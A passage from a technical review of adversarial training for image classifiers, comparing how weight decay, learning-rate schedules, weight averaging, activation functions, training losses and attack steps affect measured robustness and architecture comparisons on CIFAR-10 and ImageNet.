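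But the penalty depends on the other settings. It shrank to about half a point with extra images, and when weight averaging and the much larger WRN-70-16 were also used, the cosine schedule came out ahead by 0.24 points. The best training length also doubled with extra images, from 200 to 400 epochs. Warming up the learning rate hardly matters. When Pang and colleagues raised it gradually over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs, ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack changed by less than 0.4 points.

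### Why the two studies disagree about weight decay

With learning rate η and weight decay λ, each update of plain gradient descent is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(\nabla L + \lambda w) = (1-\eta\lambda)\,w - \eta\,\nabla L$$

so every step shrinks the weights by a factor of 1 − ηλ. That is a tiny amount per step, but an epoch of CIFAR-10 has 391 steps. Over 100 epochs at a rate of 0.1, a decay of 5×10⁻⁴ would by itself reduce the weights to about 14% of their starting size, and a decay of 1×10⁻⁴ to about 68%. The gradient pushes the other way, and the balance between the two determines how closely the network can fit the training images.

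| Weight decay | Pang and colleagues, WRN-34-10 (%) | Gowal and colleagues, WRN-28-10 (%) | Gowal and colleagues, with extra images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 45.74 | 53.58 |
| 5×10⁻⁵ | – | 49.34 | 56.31 |
| 1×10⁻⁴ | 46.43 | 50.72 | 57.40 |
| 2×10⁻⁴ | 48.72 | – | – |
| 5×10⁻⁴ | 52.19 | 50.80 | 58.41 |
| 1×10⁻³ | – | 50.44 | 58.41 |
| 5×10⁻³ | – | 47.61 | 55.10 |

Pang et al. and Gowal et al. both found a weight decay of 5×10⁻⁴ to be a good choice, but they measured very different gains from it. Raising weight decay from 1×10⁻⁴ to 5×10⁻⁴ improved robust accuracy by 5.76 points in Pang et al.'s experiments and by 0.08 points in Gowal et al.'s. Clean accuracy in Pang et al.'s experiments stayed between 85.9% and 86.1% at all three values they tested, so it did not reveal the difference in robustness.

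Nearly all of the disagreement is at low weight decay. At 5×10⁻⁴, Gowal and colleagues also trained a WRN-34-10, which scored 51.18%, about one point below Pang and colleagues' network. At 1×10⁻⁴, the two studies differ by more than four points. The question is therefore why low weight decay did much more damage in one setup than in the other.

In Pang and colleagues' experiments, networks trained with low weight decay learned faster and began to overfit sooner, well before the learning rate dropped at epoch 100. The learning curves suggest that this late drop partly explains the networks' loss of accuracy and robustness. To test this, Pang and colleagues moved the drops forward to epochs 40 and 45, just before the overfitting began. The low-decay networks then matched the others in clean accuracy but were still less robust, so a late drop can account for only some of the loss.

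The schedules of the two studies are also more alike than they look, because both keep the rate at 0.1 until epoch 100. After that, Gowal and colleagues train for 50 epochs at 0.01 and 50 at 0.001, while Pang and colleagues train for five epochs at each. It may be that a network with low weight decay needs the longer phase at reduced rates to recover. This is conjecture, but some evidence points the same way:

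- Gowal and colleagues note that their most robust checkpoint came shortly after the second drop, so the 50 epochs before it were probably useful. They observed this at the default weight decay, though.
- Pang and colleagues also tried two fast training methods with cyclic schedules of 15 and 24 epochs. Raising the decay from 2×10⁻⁴ to 5×10⁻⁴ gained only 1.1 and 1.4 points there, compared with 3.5 points under their usual schedule. The fast methods also use a different training attack, so the schedule may not be the reason.
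- *What do near-optimal learning rate schedules look like?* (2026) reports that higher weight decay favours schedules that lower the rate later. Pang and colleagues lower it 91% of the way through training, and Gowal and colleagues halfway. But the finding comes from ordinary training and concerns the fit to the training data.

The other differences seem too small to matter much. Keeping the better of two runs raises the expected score by only about 0.13 points if runs vary as much as Gowal and colleagues' baseline did, although low-decay runs may vary more. WRN-34-10 might overfit sooner than WRN-28-10 because it has about a quarter more parameters, but Pang and colleagues' WRN-34-20, with four times as many parameters as their WRN-34-10, gained almost the same amount from the higher decay, 5.68 points. The teams also used different software, and Gowal and colleagues allow for slight differences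 in preprocessing and initialisation. Eight runs would show whether the schedule is responsible, by training one network twice with each combination of the two schedules and two weight decay values.

Weight decay also cannot replace early stopping. Rice and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to the end with a range of weight decay values, and the best gave 44.8% robust accuracy, 8.3 points less than early stopping with a validation set. Values high enough to prevent robust overfitting kept the network from fitting the training images.

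### Batch size, batch normalisation and the optimiser

Larger batches mean fewer updates per epoch, and the usual correction is to raise the learning rate in proportion to the batch size. Pang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and WRN-34-10 with and without this correction. The change in the gap between the two networks' PGD-10 scores shows how much the comparison depends on the correction.

| Robust accuracy under PGD-10 (%) | Batch 64 | Batch 128 | Batch 256 | Batch 512 |
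|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Learning rate fixed at 0.1** | | | | |
| ResNet-18 | 51.31 | 53.58 | 52.20 | 50.69 |
| WRN-34-10 | 54.69 | 56.60 | 52.90 | 50.17 |
| Lead of WRN-34-10 | +3.38 | +3.02 | +0.70 | −0.52 |
| **Learning rate scaled with batch size** | | | | |
| ResNet-18 | 52.48 | 53.58 | 52.52 | 53.36 |
| WRN-34-10 | 54.86 | 56.60 | 56.09 | 55.49 |
| Lead of WRN-34-10 | +2.38 | +3.02 | +3.57 | +2.13 |

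At a batch size of 512 and an unscaled learning rate, the small network beats the large one. The comparison would seem matched because both networks share every setting, but those settings suit neither network and hurt the larger one more. When the learning rate is scaled, the larger network leads at every batch size. Gowal and colleagues, who also scaled the rate for large batches, found only modest differences between batch sizes on WRN-28-10. Without extra images, a batch size of 512 did best at 51.68%, and the other sizes from 128 to 1,024 gave 50.60% to 50.80%.

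Batch normalisation rescales a layer's outputs using their mean and variance. In "train" mode the network computes these from the current batch, and in "eval" mode it uses stored running averages. Researchers must choose a mode for the attack that creates the training images. Zhang and colleagues used eval mode for TRADES, while Rice and colleagues used train mode. Across six architectures, Pang and colleagues found that eval mode raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points and changed accuracy under AutoAttack by at most 0.34 points in either direction. The choice matters little for most robustness comparisons, but it could distort comparisons of clean accuracy.

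Pang and colleagues found much larger differences between optimisers. On WRN-34-10, gradient descent with momentum reached 52.19% accuracy under AutoAttack, Adam 46.52% and AdamW 45.79%. They tested Adam and AdamW at only one initial learning rate, 0.0001, so the figures may reflect the lack of tuning more than the optimisers.

The effect of a given weight decay also depends on the optimiser. AdamW applies the decay separately from the gradient, shrinking the weights at each step by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay. *The Shape of Events* uses an initial learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 2×10⁻⁴, so each step initially shrinks the weights by a fraction of 2×10⁻⁷. Gradient descent with the same decay and the usual learning rate of 0.1 shrinks them a hundred times as fast. Two papers can therefore report the same weight decay but regularise their networks very differently.

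### How weight decay changes the gain from width

Pang and colleagues trained both WRN-34-10 and WRN-34-20 under several recipes, so their results show whether the benefit of doubling the width depends on weight decay, although they didn't set out to study this. All the networks below use the standard ReLU activation and a perturbation bound of 8/255.

| Training loss | Weight decay | Normalisation mode | WRN-34-10, AutoAttack (%) | WRN-34-20, AutoAttack (%) | Gain from width, AutoAttack | Gain from width, PGD-10 |
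|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1×10⁻⁴ | train | 46.43 | 47.58 | +1.15 | +0.29 |
| Ordinary | 2×10⁻⁴ | train | 48.72 | 49.03 | +0.31 | −0.69 |
| Ordinary | 5×10⁻⁴ | train | 52.19 | 53.26 | +1.07 | +0.97 |
| Ordinary | 5×10⁻⁴ | eval | 51.93 | 53.14 | +1.21 | +1.00 |
| TRADES | 2×10⁻⁴ | train | 50.94 | 51.18 | +0.24 | −0.74 |
| TRADES | 2×10⁻⁴ | eval | 51.54 | 50.59 | −0.95 | −1.37 |
| TRADES | 5×10⁻⁴ | train | 53.83 | 54.22 | +0.39 | −0.01 |
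| TRADES | 5×10⁻⁴ | eval | 53.80 | 54.39 | +0.59 | +0.46 |

The ranking of the two networks reverses most clearly under TRADES with eval-mode normalisation. Under AutoAttack, the wider network scores 0.95 points lower than the narrower one at a weight decay of 2×10⁻⁴, but 0.59 points higher at 5×10⁻⁴. The higher decay raises the narrower network's score by 2.26 points and the wider one's by 3.80. The 1.54-point difference between these gains is the interaction between width and weight decay, in the notation of the first section.

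A researcher who trained both networks with the original TRADES weight decay of 2×10⁻⁴ would conclude from this pair that extra width is harmful, while one who used 5×10⁻⁴ for both would conclude that it helps. Both comparisons are properly matched. The error is far greater if the recipes also differ, because comparing the wide network at 5×10⁻⁴ with the narrow one at 2×10⁻⁴ gives an apparent gain from width of 2.85 points, nearly five times the gain when both use 5×10⁻⁴.

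This reversal is an exception under AutoAttack, where the wider network is more robust in seven of the eight recipes. With train-mode normalisation, its gain under TRADES is similar at both values of weight decay (0.24 and 0.39 points). With ordinary adversarial training, the gain is smallest at 2×10⁻⁴ and about equally large at 1×10⁻⁴ and 5×10⁻⁴, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that wide networks need more weight decay. The pattern is more consistent under PGD-10, where the wider network is less robust in all three recipes with a decay of 2×10⁻⁴ and at least as robust in all four with 5×10⁻⁴.

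These are also single runs, and several of the gains are small enough to be due to chance. Pang and colleagues did train WRN-34-10 five times under TRADES with eval mode and a weight decay of 5×10⁻⁴. It averaged 53.94%, and using that average reduces the gain from width in the last row to 0.45 points.

They also repeated that recipe with a bound of 0.031, almost exactly 8/255. In single runs, the wider network was 0.22 points behind WRN-34-10, but it was 0.14 points ahead of WRN-34-10's five-run average. The evidence that width helps at the higher decay is therefore weak under TRADES and somewhat stronger under ordinary adversarial training, where the gain exceeds a point in both modes.

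The evidence that the higher decay itself helps is much stronger. Raising the decay from 2×10⁻⁴ to 5×10⁻⁴ improved AutoAttack accuracy by more than two points at both widths, in every recipe in the table that allows the comparison. This change alone put the retrained WRN-34-10 ahead of two published WRN-34-20 networks, which had scored 53.74% and 53.42% on the AutoAttack leaderboard of the time.

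### Adaptive weight decay

A fixed weight decay competes with a gradient whose size changes during training. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, proposed to keep the two in proportion by recomputing the decay at every step:

$$\lambda_t = \kappa\,\frac{\lVert \nabla L(w_t)\rVert}{\lVert w_t\rVert}$$

The user chooses only κ, the ratio of the size of the weight-decay gradient to that of the loss gradient. The method smooths the decay coefficient λ_t over successive steps for stability and needs almost no extra computation. On CIFAR-10 with WRN-28-10, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.19% to 50.03% and clean accuracy from 84.31% to 87.08%. The search favored the baseline, covering 17 values of fixed decay and nine of κ.

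Even so, the baseline was weak. Gowal and colleagues got 50.80% from the same architecture with fixed decay, slightly more than Ghiasi and colleagues got with adaptive decay. Ghiasi and colleagues held back a tenth of the training images, trained against a seven-step attack and used a cosine schedule, which had lowered Gowal and colleagues' result by 3.3 points. Adaptive decay may therefore help mainly by reducing the robust overfitting that a poor schedule allows. On ImageNet, where Ghiasi and colleagues lowered the learning rate in steps and fixed decay didn't lead to overfitting, they report that adaptive decay performed only comparably to fixed decay.

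Their CIFAR-100 results bear directly on architecture comparisons, because they tuned both kinds of decay separately for three networks.

| | Best fixed decay | Accuracy with fixed decay (%) | Best κ | Accuracy with adaptive decay (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.00211 | 21.94 | 0.0218 | 24.98 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.00211 | 22.30 | 0.0200 | 26.73 |
| WRN-28-10 | 0.00050 | 22.53 | 0.0220 | 27.15 |

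WRN-28-10 leads ResNet-18 under AutoAttack by 0.59 points with fixed weight decay and by 2.17 with adaptive decay. Tuning the fixed decay separately for each network didn't reveal the larger gap, because no fixed value gave WRN-28-10 its full advantage. The best fixed decay also differs fourfold between the networks, while adaptive decay's best κ is nearly the same for all three. If that holds more widely, adaptive decay would make a shared recipe fairer.

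The best fixed weight decay also depends on the training length. On CIFAR-100 with WRN-28-10, it was 0.0021 for 50 epochs, 0.0028 for 100, 0.0005 for 200 and 0.00028 for 300. On CIFAR-10 it varied less, between 0.0009 and 0.0021. A researcher who trains the larger network for more epochs should therefore retune its weight decay.

### Weight averaging

Instead of testing the final weights θ, a trainer can test a running average of them. Gowal and colleagues update the average θ′ after every training step:

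$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

This exponential moving average has a decay parameter τ (unrelated to weight decay) and averages over roughly the last 1/(1 − τ) steps. At τ = 0.9975 that is 400 steps, or about one epoch of CIFAR-10 with batches of 128. The average doesn't affect training, because the trainer computes gradients only at θ.

| τ | CIFAR-10 only (%) | With extra images (%) |
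|---|---|---|
| No averaging | 50.80 | 58.41 |
| 0.95 | 50.46 | 58.12 |
| 0.975 | 50.65 | 58.37 |
| 0.99 | 51.37 | 58.69 |
| 0.995 | 52.10 | 59.14 |
| 0.9975 | 52.31 | 58.19 |
| 0.999 | 52.21 | 57.16 |

Without extra images, weight averaging gained up to 1.51 points on WRN-28-10. The three highest values of τ all gave more than 52%, so the gain is unlikely to be the result of selecting one result that was high by chance. By comparison, moving to the much larger WRN-34-20 gained about two points. If a paper averages the weights of its new architecture but not those of the baseline, the averaging could account for much of a typical gain attributed to the architecture.

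The best value of τ was lower with extra images, at 0.995, and 0.999 was more than a point worse. Part of the reason may be the batch size, which was 1,024 with extra images and 128 without them. At τ = 0.995, the average spans about 26,000 images with the smaller batches and 205,000 with the larger ones. Gowal and colleagues adjusted τ when they changed the batch size in their final networks, and a value copied from another paper needs the same adjustment if the batch size differs.

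Averaging also makes the result less sensitive to the stopping rule. The averaged network stayed near its peak for about 25 epochs, whereas the raw weights can pass their best point between checkpoints. Gowal and colleagues suggest that this accounts for some of the gain.

Their final recipe combined averaging with TRADES, a different activation function and larger batches. WRN-34-20 trained this way reached 56.86% accuracy under AutoAttack without extra images. Pang and colleagues' best recipe for the same architecture, published within days, reached 54.39%. The results differed by 2.5 points on an identical network, even though both teams had tuned their recipes carefully.

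More recent work shows that averaged weights can stay robust even when the raw weights suddenly lose their robustness. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* examines adversarial training with a single-step attack, which takes little compute but is prone to catastrophic overfitting. This failure can destroy nearly all robustness to multi-step attacks within one epoch, whereas robust overfitting sets in gradually. In one ResNet-18 run, the raw weights' accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11% in 100 batches, while their clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights, with τ = 0.9995, kept a PGD-10 accuracy between 44% and 46% throughout.

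Pan, the paper's author, also checked 11 published CIFAR-10 runs in which the raw weights had collapsed. The averaged weights never collapsed in seven of the runs, and in the other four they collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the raw weights. Pan's remedy resets the weights to their average whenever robust accuracy on validation images drops too far. The remedy depends on a training loss that keeps the averaged weights robust, and it fails with the plain single-step method.

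Before each test of the raw or averaged weights, Pan recomputed the means and variances for batch normalisation, because the stored values may not fit the averaged weights. Without this easily overlooked step, the difference between the two sets of weights disappeared.

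## Activation functions, training losses and the attack used in training

The two WRN-34-20 networks that scored 56.86% and 54.39% under AutoAttack have the same layers, but Gowal and colleagues used the SiLU activation function in theirs and Pang and colleagues used ReLU. An activation function is the nonlinear function that a network applies to each number between layers. It stays in the network after training, so it is part of the architecture. But it usually adds no weights, and researchers can change it by editing one line of code and often do so when they change the recipe. A difference in activation function therefore confounds claims about depth, width or the way layers connect, just as a difference in weight decay does.

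### The case for smooth activations

Three common activation functions are

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=\max(0,x),\qquad \mathrm{Softplus}(x)=\log(1+e^{x}),\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(x)=\frac{x}{1+e^{-x}}$$

SiLU is also called Swish. GELU has nearly the same shape. ELU leaves positive inputs unchanged and maps a negative input x to eˣ − 1. ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, while the slopes of the other three change gradually.

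Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, argued that this jump harms adversarial training, which needs good gradients both for creating the perturbations and for updating the weights. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a one-step attack and a perturbation bound of 4/255, and tested it with PGD-200. With ReLU, it reached 33.0% robust accuracy. They then kept ReLU in the network but computed the gradients as if it were a smooth function. This raised robust accuracy by 1.5 points when done only for the attack, 2.8 when done only for the weight updates, and 3.9 when done for both. Replacing ReLU with SiLU helped more. Robust accuracy reached 42.3%, and clean accuracy rose by 0.9 points.

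A test with ELU supports the argument. ELU has a kink at zero when its parameter differs from 1. Raising the parameter to 2 lowered robust accuracy by 7.9 points with ELU, but by only 0.5 points with CELU, a version that stays smooth.

Xie and colleagues also enlarged the network with both activations, so their results show how the choice of activation affects an architecture comparison.

| Robust accuracy on ImageNet, PGD-200 (%) | ReLU | SiLU | Gain from SiLU |
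|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 33.0 | 42.3 | +9.3 |
| ResNet-152 (deeper) | 39.4 | 46.0 | +6.6 |
| ResNeXt-50-32x8d (wider) | 36.7 | 45.1 | +8.4 |
| ResNet-50 with larger images | 36.9 | 44.1 | +7.2 |
| ResNeXt-152-32x8d with larger images | 46.3 | 51.2 | +4.9 |

The small network with SiLU is more robust than the network three times as deep with ReLU. The gain from extra depth falls from 6.4 points with ReLU to 3.7 with SiLU, and the deeper network's lead over the wider one falls from 2.7 points to 0.9. Xie and colleagues didn't match the deeper and wider networks in size. The choice of activation therefore affects the measured difference between architectures even when both use the same one.

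All these networks were trained against a one-step attack, so smooth gradients may have helped partly by making a weak attack stronger. Xie and colleagues found that adding a second attack step improved the ReLU network by only 0.6 points, but they didn't report results for the seven or ten steps commonly used on CIFAR-10.

### Why the results on CIFAR-10 disagree

The advantage of smooth activations is much less consistent on CIFAR-10. Gowal and colleagues compared six activations on WRN-28-10 with a ten-step training attack. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026) compared most of the same activations on ResNet-18 with DAJAT, a recipe that adds stronger data augmentation.

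| Robust accuracy (%) | Gowal and colleagues, CIFAR-10 only | Gowal and colleagues, with extra images | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 50.80 | 58.41 | 51.37 |
| Leaky ReLU | 51.00 | 58.55 | 51.24 |
| SiLU | 51.40 | 59.54 | 48.08 |
| GELU | 50.66 | 59.37 | 51.69 |
| Softplus | 50.61 | 57.83 | – |
| ELU | 49.20 | 56.48 | 43.11 |

SiLU is the best activation in Gowal and colleagues' experiments, but it scores 3.3 points below ReLU in Yu and colleagues'. In Gowal and colleagues' experiments without extra images, SiLU's lead of 0.60 points over ReLU is slightly overstated, because the ReLU figure is an average of ten runs and each of the others is the better of two. The lead of 1.13 points with extra images is too large for this difference to explain. Xie and colleagues also found mixed results on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and one-step training. GELU and Softplus beat ReLU by 0.7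 and 2.3 points under AutoAttack, but SiLU and ELU did much worse than ReLU.

The benefit of smooth activation functions also seems to depend on network size. Pang and colleagues concluded that small networks benefit more. They found that Softplus improved ResNet-18's PGD-10 score by 0.72 points. With ordinary adversarial training, it changed the PGD-10 scores of WRN-34-10 and WRN-34-20 by −0.16 and +0.27 points, and their AutoAttack scores by +0.51 and +0.38. With TRADES, their AutoAttack scores changed by +0.08 and −0.18 points. These are single runs, though, and most of the differences are within the noise.

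Weight decay is a more likely reason for the large disagreements. Pang and colleagues cut it to a tenth of the usual value for ELU and three other activations, because the networks did much worse otherwise. Huang, Lu and colleagues therefore tuned weight decay separately for ReLU, SiLU, Softplus and GELU. They also found that with the smooth activations it was crucial not to apply weight decay to the scale and shift that batch normalisation learns for each channel.

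They then compared the activations under two recipes. With the basic recipe (TRADES for 100 epochs), ReLU was at least as good as the smooth activations in most combinations of dataset and network size. With the advanced recipe (400 epochs, larger batches and weight averaging), the smooth activations outperformed ReLU on CIFAR-10, SiLU most clearly. Gowal and colleagues' final recipe, which was similar, also used SiLU. The choice of recipe could therefore favour either network when a SiLU network is compared with a ReLU network.

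The exemption probably matters because the functions respond differently to scaling. If weight decay halves the inputs to ReLU, the outputs simply halve too, since ReLU(cx) = c·ReLU(x) for any positive c. Near zero, SiLU is close to x/2 + x²/4, so shrinking its inputs makes it almost linear, and a nearly linear network has trouble fitting the data. Xie and colleagues report that SiLU raised training error on CIFAR-10 by 4.1 points and ELU by 10.6, which is consistent with underfitting.

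The same reasoning bears on the largest recent claim about activations. Yu and colleagues tested functions with adjustable sharpness, including

$$\sigma_\alpha(x)=\frac{x}{1+e^{-\alpha x}}=\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathrm{SiLU}(\alpha x)$$

whose second derivative peaks at α/2. Ordinary SiLU has α = 1, and the function approaches ReLU as α grows. Robust accuracy was highest when the peak lay between 4 and 10. At a peak of 7, three such families of functions scored 54.49% to 54.79% under AutoAttack, about three points more than ReLU. The pattern was the same on WRN-28-10 and on CIFAR-100. Yu and colleagues trained each network only once, but the gain is large and the three families agree closely, so it is unlikely to be chance.

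Their explanation is less secure. They argue that too little curvature limits what the network can learn and too much makes the loss change sharply with the weights, but they measured that sharpness on networks trained without attacks. Curvature also doesn't predict the ranking of the standard activations, since ELU has a higher peak curvature than GELU but scores 8.6 points lower. Because σ_α is a rescaled SiLU, a network with SiLU and batch normalisation can reproduce it by learning scales α times larger. The sharper function may help mainly because the network doesn't have to learn those larger scales while weight decay shrinks them. Training a SiLU network with larger initial scales and no weight decay on them would test this.

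Two other recent papers add little. *RCR-AF* (2025), by the same group, reports that another new activation beats ReLU, GELU and SiLU under AutoAttack. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2025) compared ten activations and found ReLU usually best. But its headline robust accuracy of 67.96% was measured against a one-step attack, so the ranking might not hold under a stronger attack.

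### Network families with their own activation

Some network families use an activation other than ReLU by default. EfficientNet, a family of convolutional networks designed by automatic search, uses SiLU, and most vision transformers use GELU. When a researcher compares such a family with a ReLU network, the difference includes the effect of the activation. Xie and colleagues' best EfficientNet reached 58.6% on ImageNet, 11.6 points above the previous record, set by a ResNet-152 with Softplus. They credit both the activation and the architecture, but the comparison can't separate their effects.

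Training both families with both activations can show how much of a gap depends on the activation, just as training two networks with two recipes shows how much depends on the recipe. Each combination needs its own search for weight decay, because a family's usual settings may suit only its usual activation. Someone who only wants to know which network to deploy can skip this and compare each family with its usual activation and settings, but should then attribute any lead to the whole combination.

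### The training loss

Gowal and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 with the losses from ordinary adversarial training, TRADES and MART. MART treats misclassified images differently from correctly classified ones.

| Loss | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy with extra images (%) | Robust accuracy with extra images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.85 | 50.80 | 90.93 | 58.41 |
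| TRADES | 82.74 | 51.91 | 88.36 | 59.45 |
| MART | 80.51 | 51.93 | 90.45 | 58.25 |

TRADES gains about a point both with and without extra images. MART does equally well without extra images but gains nothing with them, and its scores under weak attacks are misleadingly high.

These differences are small compared with how much the choice of loss affects an architecture comparison. Huang, Lu and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 and their own FLOP-matched RobustResNet-A1 with all three losses. The scores are averages over three runs.

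| Loss | WRN-28-10, PGD-20 (%) | RobustResNet-A1, PGD-20 (%) | Lead of RobustResNet-A1, PGD-20 | Lead of RobustResNet-A1, C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.44 | 57.62 | +5.18 | +5.09 |
| TRADES | 55.90 | 58.74 | +2.84 | +2.57 |
| MART | 57.69 | 59.34 | +1.65 | +1.54 |

The new architecture does better than the baseline with every loss, but its lead is three times as large with ordinary training as with MART. The two attacks give similar results, which suggests that MART's inflated PGD scores don't fully explain the difference. The lead shrinks mostly because the baseline gains 5.25 points from switching to MART, while RobustResNet-A1 gains 1.72. The basic recipe's default weight decay of 2×10⁻⁴ may be part of the reason, because it weakened ordinary training of wide residual networks in Pang and colleagues' experiments.

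The attack creates training images by increasing its own loss, which Gowal and colleagues varied separately from the training loss. With ordinary adversarial training, robust accuracy was 50.80% when the attack used cross-entropy, 48.53% when it used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and 48.79% when it used the margin, which is the gap between the highest wrong score and the correct one. The margin version had looked best when tested with a 40-step attack, at 54.72%, but this apparent advantage came from gradient masking. With TRADES, cross-entropy gave 0.85 points higher robust accuracy than the usual divergence without extra images, but 0.47 points lower with them.

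### The number of steps and the training radius

Each attack step requires one gradient computation and the weight update requires another, so training with K steps takes roughly K + 1 gradient computations per batch. Gowal and colleagues varied K on WRN-28-10 and adjusted the step size to match.

| Attack steps in training | Cost relative to 10 steps | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy with extra images (%) |
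|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 70.31 | 33.48 | 41.79 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 87.84 | 47.75 | 53.93 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 87.98 | 47.91 | 55.49 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 86.32 | 50.05 | 57.93 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 84.85 | 50.80 | 58.41 |
| 16 | 1.5 | 85.90 | 51.31 | 58.87 |

Increasing the training attack from four steps to ten adds 2.9 points of robust accuracy, more than replacing WRN-28-10 with WRN-34-20 does. Going from ten to sixteen adds only half a point and takes about 50% more computation. Because attacking a large network takes a lot of computation, researchers may be tempted to use fewer steps for it than for the baseline, which would put the large network at a disadvantage.

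The bound on perturbations during training, called the training radius, can also differ from the bound used in testing. When Gowal and colleagues raised the training radius from 8/255 to 9.6/255 but still tested at 8/255, ordinary training improved from 50.80% to 51.81%, almost the same as TRADES trained at 8/255. They describe the benefit for TRADES as inconsistent, but without extra images TRADES gained 0.89 points at 8.8/255, about as much as ordinary training did at that radius. With extra images, a larger radius helped ordinary training by at most 0.36 points and made TRADES slightly worse. A difference in training radius could produce a gap of up to about one percentage point between two otherwise identical networks.

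### Catastrophic overfitting in one-step training

The usual attack in one-step training is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every colour value by the full bound in the direction that raises the loss. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, then

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} g^{\top}\delta = \epsilon\,\|g\|_1 \quad\text{at}\quad \delta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$$

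FGSM finds the worst perturbation if the loss is linear across the allowed region. If the loss surface bends, a network can learn to classify the FGSM image correctly while still misclassifying images with other perturbations within the bound, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), a PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, became more accurate under FGSM just as its accuracy under PGD-10 collapsed.

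Researchers have several accounts of what the network learns at that point:

- *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023) proposes that the network reads the label from the perturbation itself. After the collapse, accuracy also rose quickly on FGSM images computed from random labels.
- *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024) finds that the early layers change first and most, and blames shortcuts that defend only against one-step attacks.
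- Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, brought on the collapse by altering the training images, so the data also play a part.
- Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the perturbation to the trigger of a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network return a particular label. They consider that a systematic explanation was still missing.

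Larger networks seem to collapse more easily. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting* reports that WRN-28-10 collapsed earlier than ResNet-18. In *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization* (2024), FGSM with a random start worked on PreActResNet-18 at 8/255 but collapsed on a WRN-34. Methods meant to prevent collapse can also fail on larger networks. In *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training* (2022), one method that worked on PreActResNet-18 left WRN-34-10 with 0% robust accuracy. Another method reached 46.0% under AutoAttack on the larger network, and two more reached only 20% to 30%.

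One reason may be that a larger network can fit the shortcut faster. *ZeroGrad* (2021) needed a stronger safeguard for WRN-34-10 than for PreActResNet-18, and suggests that more filters make a network more vulnerable to large weight updates. Wu and colleagues also found that wider networks tended to have larger input gradients, although a large gradient alone doesn't make the loss surface curved. These comparisons don't separate the effects of depth and width, because the larger networks were both deeper and wider.

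The recipe can also determine whether a given network collapses. *Fast is better than free* (2020) lists starting the attack from zero, using too large a step, and certain schedules and training lengths among the causes. Pang and colleagues trained WRN-34-10 with that paper's random-start method for 15 epochs and got 44.06% under AutoAttack, so the collapse isn't inevitable at this size. Gowal and colleagues' much lower one-step score of 33.48% came from a 200-epoch schedule. Their network's low clean accuracy suggests early stopping picked a checkpoint from before a collapse. If so, the score reflects the schedule as much as the attack.

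In *Make Some Noise*, De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) avoid the collapse at larger bounds by adding stronger noise before the step and not clipping the result back to the bound.

### What to fix, tune and report

| Setting | In the comparison | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | The same in both networks, or both activations in each | The function, and whether weight decay covers the normalisation parameters |
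| Weight decay | Tuned for each activation | The values tried and chosen |
| Training loss | The same, with the main result repeated under a second loss | The loss, and β for TRADES |
| Loss used by the attack | The same; the margin loss risks gradient masking | The loss, if it differs from the usual one |
| Attack steps | The same, and preferably ten | Number of steps, step size and starting point |
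| Training radius | Equal to the test bound, or tuned for both networks | The radius in training and in the test |

If the budget allows only one-step training, the researcher should measure both networks' accuracy under PGD on held-out images at every epoch. If a network's accuracy collapses to near zero, its training has failed, and the researcher should retrain it with a stronger safeguard before comparing the two, because the failure may have causes other than a less robust architecture.

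## Extra images, generated images and training compute

Among recipes that avoid overfitting and collapse, the choice of training data affects robust accuracy most. Gowal and colleagues raised the robust accuracy of WRN-28-10 from 50.80% to 58.41% by adding 500,000 images, more than three times the gain they got from moving to WRN-34-20. The images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, which has no CIFAR-10 labels, so a classifier trained in the ordinary way labeled them.

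Training with the extra images also lasted longer, covering about 20 million images, counting repeats, compared with 10 million without them. The longer training can't explain the gain, because doubling the training length on CIFAR-10 alone slightly lowered robust accuracy.

Robust accuracy also depends on how the extra images are selected. The usual method is to remove duplicates of the CIFAR-10 test images, score the remaining images with a classifier, and keep the highest-scoring ones in each class. When Gowal and colleagues repeated this with another classifier, the new set of 500,000 images gave 59.12%, 0.71 points more than the old one. A set of 200,000 gave 57.29% and a set of a million gave 58.89%, so more images did not always help. Images further down the ranking are less likely to show any of the ten classes.

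They also raised the share of extra images in each batch from 50% to 70%, which added 0.95 points, about as much as the 0.96-point lead on which they based their claim about depth. Two papers that both report using "500,000 extra images" could therefore get results that differ by as much as a typical architecture effect, even with the same architecture.

### How generated images enter training

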